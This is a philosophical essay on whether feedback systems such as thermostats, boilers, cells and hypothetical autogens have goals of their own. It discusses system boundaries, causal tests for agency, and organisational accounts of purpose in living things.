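Suppose a steam boiler heats the room and has its own regulator to maintain steam pressure. When the room cools, the thermostat opens a valve to let steam into the radiator. The pressure in the boiler drops, and the regulator makes the boiler burn more fuel until the pressure recovers. The thermostat's correction to the room temperature is therefore a disturbance in the boiler's control loop.

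The boiler contains a complete loop, so we have as much reason to credit it with a goal as we do the heated room. But its goal is steady pressure, not a warm room. On a summer day when it is 25 °C outside, the thermostat keeps the valve shut, but the boiler still maintains its steam pressure. If 200 watts leak into the room through the boiler's casing, the room settles at 27 °C, because it loses 100 watts for each degree above the outside temperature. By regulating its pressure correctly, the boiler has further heated a room that was already above its set point.

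McCarthy's house had a similar arrangement. The furnace thermostat controlled the water temperature, and the other two thermostats controlled the room temperatures. A part like this has its own goal and a function in the larger system. The boiler's function is to supply steam for heating, and people who say that it is trying to warm the house confuse this function with its goal.

Living cells are a more complicated case. A cell keeps its salt and water within limits, and much of the machinery for this is in the cell itself. Tugby reports Boorse's view that an organism's highest goals are survival and reproduction, and that each of its working subsystems contributes to them in some way. Healthy cells usually contribute by staying alive. But a cancer cell also keeps its interior steady, and doing so may help kill the animal. In an embryo's hand, cells between the fingers break themselves down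 so that the fingers can separate, contributing to the animal's development by ending their own regulation. These conflicts would not arise if a cell simply had the animal's goal.

People can also reason wrongly from the whole to the part. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Some critics replied that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle then imagined that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that the system therefore doesn't either, because it is now just a part of him.

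McCarthy compares the man to Mr Hyde, carrying out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy argues that Jekyll does, if certain other conditions are met. Whether any such process could understand Chinese is a much larger question. But McCarthy is right that Searle's last step needs more support, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a boiler holds its pressure steady in a house that holds nothing else steady.

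### How much of a mind its goal needs

In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks whether the bearer of a mind's goal must be nearly the whole mind. He distinguishes the element that specifies the goal from the "telophore", or goal-bearer, which is the smallest set of elements sufficient to make the specification determine what the mind eventually brings about. For an idealised agent, the specification could be a utility function, which scores possible outcomes. Without a telophore, he writes, it is "just an inscription on a box". Similarly, the number on the dial of a disconnected thermostat has no effect on the room's temperature.

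Benson-Tilsen thinks it is too broad to count everything in the agent except the utility function as the telophore. The other parts seem to belong because the agent needs a model of the world to predict what its actions would lead to, a procedure for searching through the possible outcomes, and some way of turning the result into action. But to understand why the agent reaches its goal, we only need to know that its model correctly predicts the consequences of the actions it might take, not every detail of the model.

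This narrows down what an observer has to know, but the goal still needs the model. Similarly, we can understand the heated room's loop without knowing the heater's make, since any heater with enough power would do, but the loop still needs a heater. The argument works better for the model's contents. Someone who intends to phone her sister at six could forget every French verb she knows without losing the intention or the ability to carry it out. The goal may therefore need most kinds of machinery in a mind but only a small part of what the mind has learned.

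Benson-Tilsen also gives a case in which the bearer of the goal, the telophore, is larger than the mind. If a human can modify a mind in any way, nothing inside that mind explains why its goal survives the human's inspection, so the telophore extends across both the mind and the human. He concedes that we lack the concepts to draw tight boundaries around telophores. His reasoning about the human could also extend the boundary of a heating system to include the householder, who could throw the thermostat away at any time, but we would not normally count the householder's restraint as part of the system.

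### Widening the boundary until the property appears

Crediting a part with too much has an opposite error, which is to enlarge the system until it has the property we are looking for. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) describes this error in arguments about whether AI systems are conscious. Some researchers look for features that theories associate with consciousness, such as memory, planning and self-monitoring. In an AI product, the memory may be in a database, one run of a language model may do the planning, and a separate program may check the results. The user sees all of this under a single name.

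Khadangi objects that even if every feature on the list belongs to something in the product, it doesn't follow that any one thing has them all. If one member of a family speaks French, another plays the piano and a third can drive, there may still be nobody who can do all three. Khadangi points out that if we draw a system's boundary widely enough, we can group almost any collection of properties under one noun phrase, and if we draw it narrowly enough, the properties are divided among separate systems.

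We would make the same mistake about purposes if we said that a house has a goal, remembers how cold it used to get and plans ahead, just because it contains a thermostat with a set point, a diary that records past winters and a calendar on which someone has written "bleed radiators". The thermostat doesn't respond to the diary or the calendar, so drawing a boundary around all three doesn't change what the heating does.

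As a remedy, Khadangi would require anyone who attributes consciousness to first identify a process whose boundaries and persistence don't depend on the character the user meets. The requirement is sensible for goals too. Anyone who attributes either property to a system should have a reason to include each part, other than the wish to find the property. The system can still be large, since the heated room is larger than its thermostat.

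### Finding the boundary of the heated room

For a feedback loop, experiments can supply such a reason. The procedure has four steps.

1. Name the variable that the system is supposed to hold steady.
2. Disturb it, and check that it moves much less than it would if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Freeze the output of one part at the value it had before the disturbance, and disturb the variable again. Do this for each part in turn.
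4. Keep the parts whose freezing ends the regulation.

In the example of the room with the proportional heater, the variable is the room's temperature and the disturbance is a drop in the outside air temperature from 5 to −5 °C. The room cools from 18.5 to 17.5 °C when everything is working, but would cool to 8.5 °C with no correction.

| Part | Value at which we freeze its output | Room at −5 °C outside | Does regulation end? |
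| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | A reading of 18.5 °C | 8.5 °C | Yes |
| Controller | An order for 1,350 W | 8.5 °C | Yes |
| Heater | 1,350 W of heat | 8.5 °C | Yes |
| Dial | 20 °C | 17.5 °C | No |
| Mains supply | Its normal voltage | 17.5 °C | No |
| Walls | A heat loss of 1,350 W | 18.5 °C | No |

The procedure keeps the sensor, the controller, the heater and the room's air, which carries heat to the sensor and whose temperature is the variable. The box on the wall contains only the sensor and the controller.

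The procedure picks out only the parts that do the regulating, so it excludes the dial. The dial determines which temperature the loop holds, but a part can set the target without taking part in the correction.

The result for the walls is more surprising, since most descriptions of the loop would include them. If their heat loss stays at 1,350 watts whatever the weather, the cold outside cannot affect the room, which stays at 18.5 °C. The heater still corrects for other disturbances. If guests add 500 watts, it turns itself down, and the room warms by only about 0.6 degrees. The walls are therefore mainly where the effect of the weather enters the loop.

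But suppose we remove the walls instead of holding their heat loss constant, so that the air around the heater loses 10,000 watts for each degree by which it is warmer than its surroundings. The same drop in outside temperature then cools that air by about 9.2 degrees, even if the heater has all the power it needs. By this test, the walls are essential. We learn whether the correction travels through the walls by holding their heat loss constant, and whether it can work without them by removing them, so someone has to decide which question matters.

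The mains supply raises a similar difficulty. Freezing its voltage makes no difference, because the voltage hardly changes. But if we freeze the power it delivers to the heater at 1,350 watts, the heater cannot respond to the cold and the regulation ends. The power station therefore falls inside the boundary only if we describe the supply by the power it delivers rather than by its voltage. The experiment doesn't determine which description to use, though treating a steady voltage as a background condition, like air pressure, seems natural.

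Backup systems cause a different problem. Suppose two heaters share the work, each with its own sensor and controller, and each giving 450 watts per degree of error. If we freeze one at the 675 watts it gives when it is 5 °C outside, the other makes up some of the difference, and the room cools to about 16.7 °C. That is a drop of 1.8 degrees instead of 1, but the room is still far from 8.5 °C. Applied strictly, the fourth step would discard both heaters and leave nothing doing the regulating. We therefore have to freeze parts together as well as one at a time, and count a part if freezing it noticeably weakens the regulation.

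The choice of variable also decides which loop we find. In the steam-heated house, freezing the room's sensor doesn't affect whether the boiler holds its pressure, so the boundary for pressure lies around the boiler. If we choose the room's temperature instead, the boundary also includes the thermostat and the valve. These results don't conflict, because they are about different goals.

### "Discovering Agents"

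Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal test for a more demanding property, agency. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its rule for choosing actions if those actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

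Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right square 90 per cent of the time and in the left square otherwise. The mouse can go either way, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left. It should also do so if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four.

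Kenton and colleagues represent this with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe what happens in one trial, such as which way the mouse chooses and where it ends up. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind those events, such as how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually is and how the mouse chooses. They identify an agent by checking whether the rule for choosing responds to changes in the other rules, and stops responding if the choice no longer has any effect.

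A further experiment distinguishes the goal from the means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The method can therefore identify both the part that chooses and the outcome it chooses for. Kenton and colleagues remark that Flint's definition of an optimizing system, by contrast, doesn't specify which part is the agent and which is its environment.

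They apply the test to a thermostat by changing its heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. This agrees with the result of swapping the wires, and it applies to the complete heating system as well as the wall unit. The boundary procedure and the causal test therefore give different answers about the heated room, which regulates its temperature but would not change how it does so. Ashby's homeostat would probably satisfy both, because after he reversed a connection, it kept changing its settings until it was stable again.

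Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have designed the thermostat differently if they had known about the change to the heater. They conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They have a reason for including the designers, who are the ones that would respond to the change, even though this looks like widening the boundary until the property appears. The reason is good while the designers are still at work. A thermostat that has been on the wall for twenty years is more like the heating program whose training had ended, because nobody would redesign it if someone altered the heater tomorrow.

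The researcher also has to choose which variables to include, and the model contains an agent only if the designers are included. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that "Discovering Agents" doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott also co-wrote "Discovering Agents".

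MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that needs no mechanism variables and comes in degrees. It asks how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. For each choice, they take the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the system actually did, and average the results. Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal scores

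0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

and a random guess between two directions scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most that a single choice between two options allows.

The measure is always zero for a goal that the system's choices cannot affect. McCarthy's thermostat with the cut wires therefore scores zero for keeping the room comfortable, even if it still registers how cold the room is. The measure handles reversed wiring less well, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such cases a negative score, though they keep the simpler version.

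Someone still has to choose which part to measure. Suppose a wall switch turns a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and the room is cold half the time. The switch scores 0.69 for keeping the room comfortable. The heater also scores 0.69, because the switch's signal always determines what the heater does.

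## Whether the purpose is the system's own or its designer's

Experiments can show which parts hold a room near 20 °C, but a householder chose that temperature. Someone could therefore accept that the whole loop regulates the temperature and still deny that it has a purpose of its own. On this view, the heating is like a knife, which is for cutting only because people make knives and cut things with them.

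Philosophers call a purpose extrinsic if a designer or user gives it to a system, and intrinsic if it is the system's own. As Nahas explains, Aristotle and Kant both thought intrinsic purpose was a defining feature of living things. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "intrinsic" differently when they called a homing torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", since their description could be true even if all the torpedo's purposes came from the navy.

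### Counting the householder in

Someone who thinks the purpose belongs to the loop could reply that the loop should include the householder. The system would then have chosen its own temperature, so the purpose would be its own.

The householder and the equipment can certainly form a loop. Suppose the householder wants the room to be at exactly 20 °C and keeps adjusting the dial until it is. If D is the dial setting, the room with the proportional heater settles where

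900 × (D − T) = 100 × (T − A)

For T to be 20, D has to be about 21.7 when it is 5 °C outside and about 22.8 when it is −5 °C. The householder removes the offset, as integral action would.

But on the colder night the equipment is correcting towards 22.8 °C, a temperature that nobody wants. The equipment's goal therefore differs from the householder's, even though the householder's wishes explain both. If the householder goes away for a week, the equipment will keep correcting towards that temperature.

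Including the householder also makes the claim much less interesting. The larger system has a purpose of its own only because it contains a person, so it tells us nothing about whether a machine could have one. And if choosing the temperature puts the householder inside the loop, it is hard to exclude a landlord who limited the dial's range.

The original objection is also weak because it assumes that a purpose belongs to whoever it came from. If a hospital manager tells a nurse to keep a ward at 22 °C, the nurse now has that goal, even though the manager chose the number. She could have refused, and she has her own reasons for agreeing, such as her patients' comfort or her wages. If the heating has no purpose of its own, the reason must be some difference between it and the nurse other than where the goal came from.

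### Purposes for a system and purposes in it

In 1969, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished between a purpose for a system and a purpose in it. Roughly, the purpose for a system is what people want from it, and the purpose in it is the goal it pursues. If a landlord installs heating to prevent damp and a tenant uses it to keep warm, there are two purposes for the heating but only one in it, which is to bring the room to the temperature on the dial.

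The distinction answers part of the objection, because the householder's purpose for the heating does not rule out a purpose in the heating itself. But it does not settle whose purpose that would be, since a purpose might be in a system only because someone put it there.

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, preferred to define a system's purpose without reference to intentions. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he argued that the purpose of a system is what it does, and that it is pointless to credit a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts slowly between repair shops. The company may have wanted to tie up less money in stock, but Beer, as a customer, described it as a system for not supplying spare parts.

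The maxim usefully corrects designers who judge a machine by their hopes for it, but it is less useful for identifying a purpose, because any system does many things. On a cold night the heating warms the room, but it also uses electricity and dries the air. We could read "what it does" as what the system holds steady against disturbances, which would pick out the temperature. But the maxim still does not account well for failure, since it implies that a heater that constantly jams at full power has the purpose of overheating the room.

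Beer might not have objected, because he held that an observer imputes a system's purpose to it. The spare-parts system can then have one purpose for the company and another for its customers. But if observers impute all purposes, no system has a purpose of its own.

### Serving a purpose and having one

According to Bich's *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024), the central point of the philosopher Hans Jonas's "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953) is that serving a purpose differs from having one. A feedback mechanism on its own serves goals that come from outside it but has none itself.

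Jonas thought that a being with purposes must need something for itself. A machine with feedback exists whether or not it is running, so the heating can stay off from May to October without harm. An animal has to keep breathing and feeding, or it will soon die. The nurse has the same kind of need, which may be why she can make the goal of a warm ward her own in a way that the heating cannot.

Jonas seems right about the heating, but need cannot be the whole answer. A candle flame also has to keep burning to exist, and hardly anyone thinks it has purposes. Jonas could reply that the flame does not care whether it goes out, but then he would have to explain what makes something care, which is at least as hard as explaining purpose.

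Nahas takes a similar lesson from Jonas's generation of European critics, that a goal has to originate in an agent. On this view, an artefact's function also depends on agents. The temperature sensor has a function because it takes part in an activity that contributes to someone's goal of being warm. Nahas concludes that the cyberneticians had the order of explanation backwards when they modelled animals on machines, because we can't explain what a machine is for without referring to agents.

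This is persuasive about functions but less so about regulation, because the chance-built heating system on the uninhabited planet would regulate its room even with no agents around.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Bich and the philosopher of biology Matteo Mossio tried to say what is special about living things without assuming that they care about anything. Their organisational account starts with constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay the same while it happens. A pipe constrains the water flowing through it, and an enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up.

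Organisms make many of their own constraints, whereas water does not make the pipe that constrains its flow. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Bich and Mossio call this closure of constraints. Each constraint depends on at least one other for its production or upkeep, and that other constraint depends on it in turn, directly or through further constraints.

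Bich writes that on this view "a biological system is what it does". Bich means that the system would not exist if it stopped doing what it does, which is a different claim from Beer's maxim despite the similar wording. The system's goal is to maintain the conditions of its own existence, or at least those it can affect.

The account also gives a standard of success that nobody had to set. A cell membrane that leaks has failed to do what the rest of the cell needs. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply the same idea to the heart. The liver, lungs and other organs can keep going only if the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate, which depends on what those organs are doing at the time.

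### Body temperature and room temperature

Suppose a cold wind starts to cool both a heated room and a person.

| Question | Heated room | Human body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What detects the cold? | The sensor on the wall | Nerve cells in the skin and inside the body |
| What corrects for it? | The heater | Shivering muscles, and blood vessels that narrow in the skin |
| What does the correction hold steady? | A temperature near the dial setting | A temperature near 37 °C |
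| What does the warmth do for the parts that produce it? | Almost nothing | It keeps them working |
| What happens if the correction fails? | The room gets cold but the equipment is unharmed | The person may die |
| What replaces worn parts? | A repairer, with parts from a factory | The body, with material from food |

The room and the body correct for cold in similar ways, but only the body needs the warmth to keep correcting. Heating equipment still works in a room at 5 °C. But if a person's temperature falls to about 30 °C, shivering usually stops, because the nerves and muscles that produce the warmth also need it to work.

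A room's temperature has to suit the people who use the room, and a householder can turn the thermostat down to 15 °C without harming the equipment. A human body, however, couldn't be expected to keep working at 25 °C, so its temperature has to suit the body itself.

The table makes the contrast look slightly cleaner than it is. Many boilers have a frost thermostat, which turns the boiler on when the water in its pipes is close to freezing. Frozen pipes can burst, and the boiler could not heat anything if they did, so it is protecting a condition of its own operation. It makes none of its own parts and so falls far short of closure, but it does a little of what the body does, which suggests that the difference is one of degree.

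Someone might also object that natural selection set the body's temperature, much as the householder set the room's. Evolutionary accounts trace the purposes of traits to selection among an organism's ancestors. Bich reports a common reply that selection presupposes organisms that already keep themselves alive. Selection was therefore not the first source of self-maintenance, though it may still have fixed the figure of 37 °C. But a body temperature of 25 °C would be bad for us however that figure was fixed, because severe cold could stop an animal's heart even if the animal had come together by chance and had no ancestors.

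### Adding regulation

Bich now thinks that the original account was both too wide and too narrow. It was too wide because it might include whirlpools and the regular currents that form in a thin layer of water heated from below. On some interpretations, these patterns constrain the water's movement, which in turn maintains the patterns. Ecosystems may also maintain themselves in this way, though people do not readily say that ecosystems pursue goals.

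The narrowness is a bigger problem. The original account covers whether a system keeps itself going but leaves out the different ways it might do so. A cell doesn't carry on all its activities at once. It uses glucose to make ATP, its energy-supplying molecule, only when ATP is low, and it divides only at certain times. Similarly, a fever raises the temperature that the body defends, and a hibernating animal lets its temperature fall far. Closure alone does not explain how an organism comes to do one of these things rather than another.

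Bich's remedy is to add regulatory control, in which some constraints respond to conditions inside or outside the organism by changing what other constraints do. A kinase, for example, is an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off in response to a signal. The revised account identifies five things in any purposeful activity, which for shivering might be:

1. The condition that affects the organism is a fall in its temperature.
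2. The action it takes is to contract its muscles rapidly.
3. The controlling part is a region at the base of the brain.
4. That region changes the activity of muscles that the body otherwise uses for movement.
5. The heat helps to keep the organs working, including the brain and the muscles.

Jonas distinguished serving a purpose, as a part can, from having one, as an organism can. Bich adds that an organism can also actively pursue a purpose by changing what it does to suit the circumstances. This excludes whirlpools, because it requires one constraint to control another and a whirlpool has only one. Bich admits that ecosystems remain an open case.

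The revised account also allows for mistakes. Alcohol widens the blood vessels in the skin, so someone who drinks in the cold can feel warmer while losing heat faster. The original account gives little basis for calling this a mistake unless the drinker dies. On the revised account, the body is regulating its temperature badly even if the drinker gets home safely.

The revision brings the account much closer to cybernetics. The brain region that starts the shivering does much the same job as a thermostat, so the account now requires both the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues described and the self-maintenance that Jonas found missing. The heated room has only the feedback. According to Bich, *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection* goes further and treats regulation as a source of purpose in itself, because a regulator selects among the states of whatever it regulates. That view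 makes it harder to explain why a thermostat has no purpose of its own, since a thermostat also selects whether a heater is on or off.

### Who benefits

García-Valdecasas (2021) criticises the original account on different grounds in *On the naturalisation of teleology*. He argues, as Bedau does, that behaviour has a purpose only if it benefits something, and he objects that the organisational account never specifies what it benefits.

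His example is a set of three kinds of molecule. A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The set keeps itself going, much as an organism does. But the process makes new molecules, so the original ones gain nothing. García-Valdecasas rejects the suggestion that the set or the type of molecule benefits, because he considers both to be only abstractions.

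He also warns against confusing what something makes possible with what it is for. A heart makes heart attacks possible, but that is not what it is for. He quotes Hacker, who applies the same point to thermostats and sweat glands. Hacker thinks a thermostat has a function because someone designed it to do some good, and sweat glands have one because of what they do for the animal.

The heart does not seem to be a problem for the organisational account. Heart attacks do nothing to keep hearts in existence, so the account can exclude them without mentioning a beneficiary. The three molecules are a better example of a problem for it, because each kind helps keep its own kind in existence, and it still seems odd to say that the molecules have a purpose.

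### The autogen

García-Valdecasas prefers a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon starts from the fact that self-organising processes tend to use up whatever drives them. A candle flame burns its own wax, and the three kinds of molecule multiply until their raw materials run out. If life began with such processes, something must have stopped them from destroying the conditions they depended on.

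Deacon's suggestion is that two of these processes could hold each other back. His minimal case is the autogen, a hypothetical virus-like particle that needs no host. It works in five steps:

1. A group of molecules speed up one another's production, as A, B and C do.
2. One by-product is a molecule that assembles into shells, as the proteins in the coat of a virus do.
3. Shells tend to form where the reaction is fastest, so they tend to enclose the molecules that are reacting.
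4. A closed shell cuts off the raw materials, and the reaction stops before it has used them all up.
5. If something breaks the shell where there are raw materials, the reaction starts again and produces a new shell, or sometimes more than one.

The process thus lets the autogen repair itself and even reproduce. García-Valdecasas argues that the two processes together form an individual, and that this individual is the beneficiary that the organisational account lacks.

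The autogen may not solve the problem, however. After a break, the new shell may consist of different molecules, and one autogen can become two. The thing that survives is then a pattern that different molecules can form, much like the "set" that García-Valdecasas dismissed as an abstraction. He could reply that the autogen, unlike the three molecules, works against its own dissolution. This is a real difference in behaviour, but someone who doubts that continuing to burn is good for a flame could also doubt that getting a new shell is good for an autogen.

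The autogen also fails the stricter rule for feedback, which the heated room meets and which requires a measurement that controls a separate supply of energy. Nothing in the autogen measures whether its shell is intact, because a break in the shell lets in the raw materials that restart the reaction. If chemists ever make an autogen, it will maintain itself without regulating itself in the strict sense.

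### Purposes that do not serve survival

Even if an organism's first goal is to keep itself going, people have many goals that do nothing to keep them alive. A hunger striker's goal is her own if any goal is, yet pursuing it harms her body.

Nahas describes a trade-off between two theories of purpose in organisms. The organisational account, which Nahas calls the autonomy theory, explains what a system must be like physically to have purposes, but allows only a narrow range of them. The rival "ecological" account treats organisms' agency as an observable fact, so it can describe a much wider range of goals, but it risks leaving unclear which systems it applies to.

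Nahas builds on the ecological account and proposes that agents are systems that pursue a way of life, meaning many activities that fit together over a lifetime. This describes the hunger striker fairly well, since a political cause can be central to a person's life. But a heating system also has a regular round of activities over the year, and to explain why this is not a way of life, we would probably have to return to self-maintenance.

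Barandiaran and Rama keep self-maintenance but apply it to behaviour as well as the body. Habits tend to maintain themselves because repeating an action strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that support it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a large web of habits that depend on one another can amount to an identity. An action can then succeed or fail by the standards of that identity, whether or not it helps the body. On this account, the hunger strike could express a way of acting that the striker has built up over years and would lose if she gave in.

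Barandiaran and Rama also set out three minimal requirements for behaviour with a purpose. The system must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it to deal with disturbances, and end it in a way that makes sense given the goal. The system may recognise success and move on, persist, or give up.

An ordinary on-off thermostat seems to come close to meeting these requirements. It starts the heater when the room is cold, leaves it on longer in colder weather, and stops it when the room is warm enough. But it lacks the web of other goals that Barandiaran and Rama think a goal must belong to. When the heater can't keep up on a very cold night, the thermostat leaves it on indefinitely, whereas a person might give up and put on a jumper. The three requirements alone therefore don't explain why the thermostat's goal isn't its own, so the explanation again has to come from self-maintenance.

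The web of goals also helps explain mistakes. In a well-known experiment, a baby finds a toy several times in place A, watches someone hide it in place B, and still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama think that these babies meet all three requirements and err because their goals and habits are poorly coordinated. The reach is a mistake by the baby's own standard, because the baby wanted the toy.

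### Designed systems with purposes of their own

If self-maintenance is what makes a purpose a system's own, then it should not matter whether someone designed the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept the usual contrast, on which a designer or user assigns a thermostat's function, while the parts of an organism work to maintain the organism itself. But they regard this as only one difference among several, and they do not think it is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. They distinguish four properties that writers often run together:

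- Autonomy is the ability of a system to regenerate the constraints that make it what it is.
- Goal-directedness is a tendency to maintain whatever keeps the system viable.
- Agency is the ability to anticipate, and to adjust dealings with the surroundings accordingly, through the system's own organisation.
- Open-endedness is the ability to change what the system measures, how it acts and what it needs in order to survive.

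López-Díaz and Gershenson do not treat these as successive levels, and they want experiments to show which of them a given system has. By their definition, the heated room is not even goal-directed, because the equipment does not depend on the temperature it maintains. They worry that if we credit a system with agency whenever an observer can find a state it prefers, we can no longer tell its own standards from functions that people have given it. That is a good reason not to call the heated room an agent, but a weaker reason to deny that it has a goal, since we can say that it has one and that the goal is not its own.

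Their approach also suggests that whether a machine has purposes of its own depends on whether it maintains itself, not on who made it. This would apply to AI systems, which Harvey and Jaeger say have no such purposes.

A cell that people designed would be a clearer case. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, but suppose someone built one to make insulin. The cell would also maintain itself and divide, and making insulin would use up material it needs for both. If a mutation stopped one of its descendants from making insulin, that cell might grow faster than the others. The designer would call it defective, but nothing would have gone wrong by the cell's own standard.
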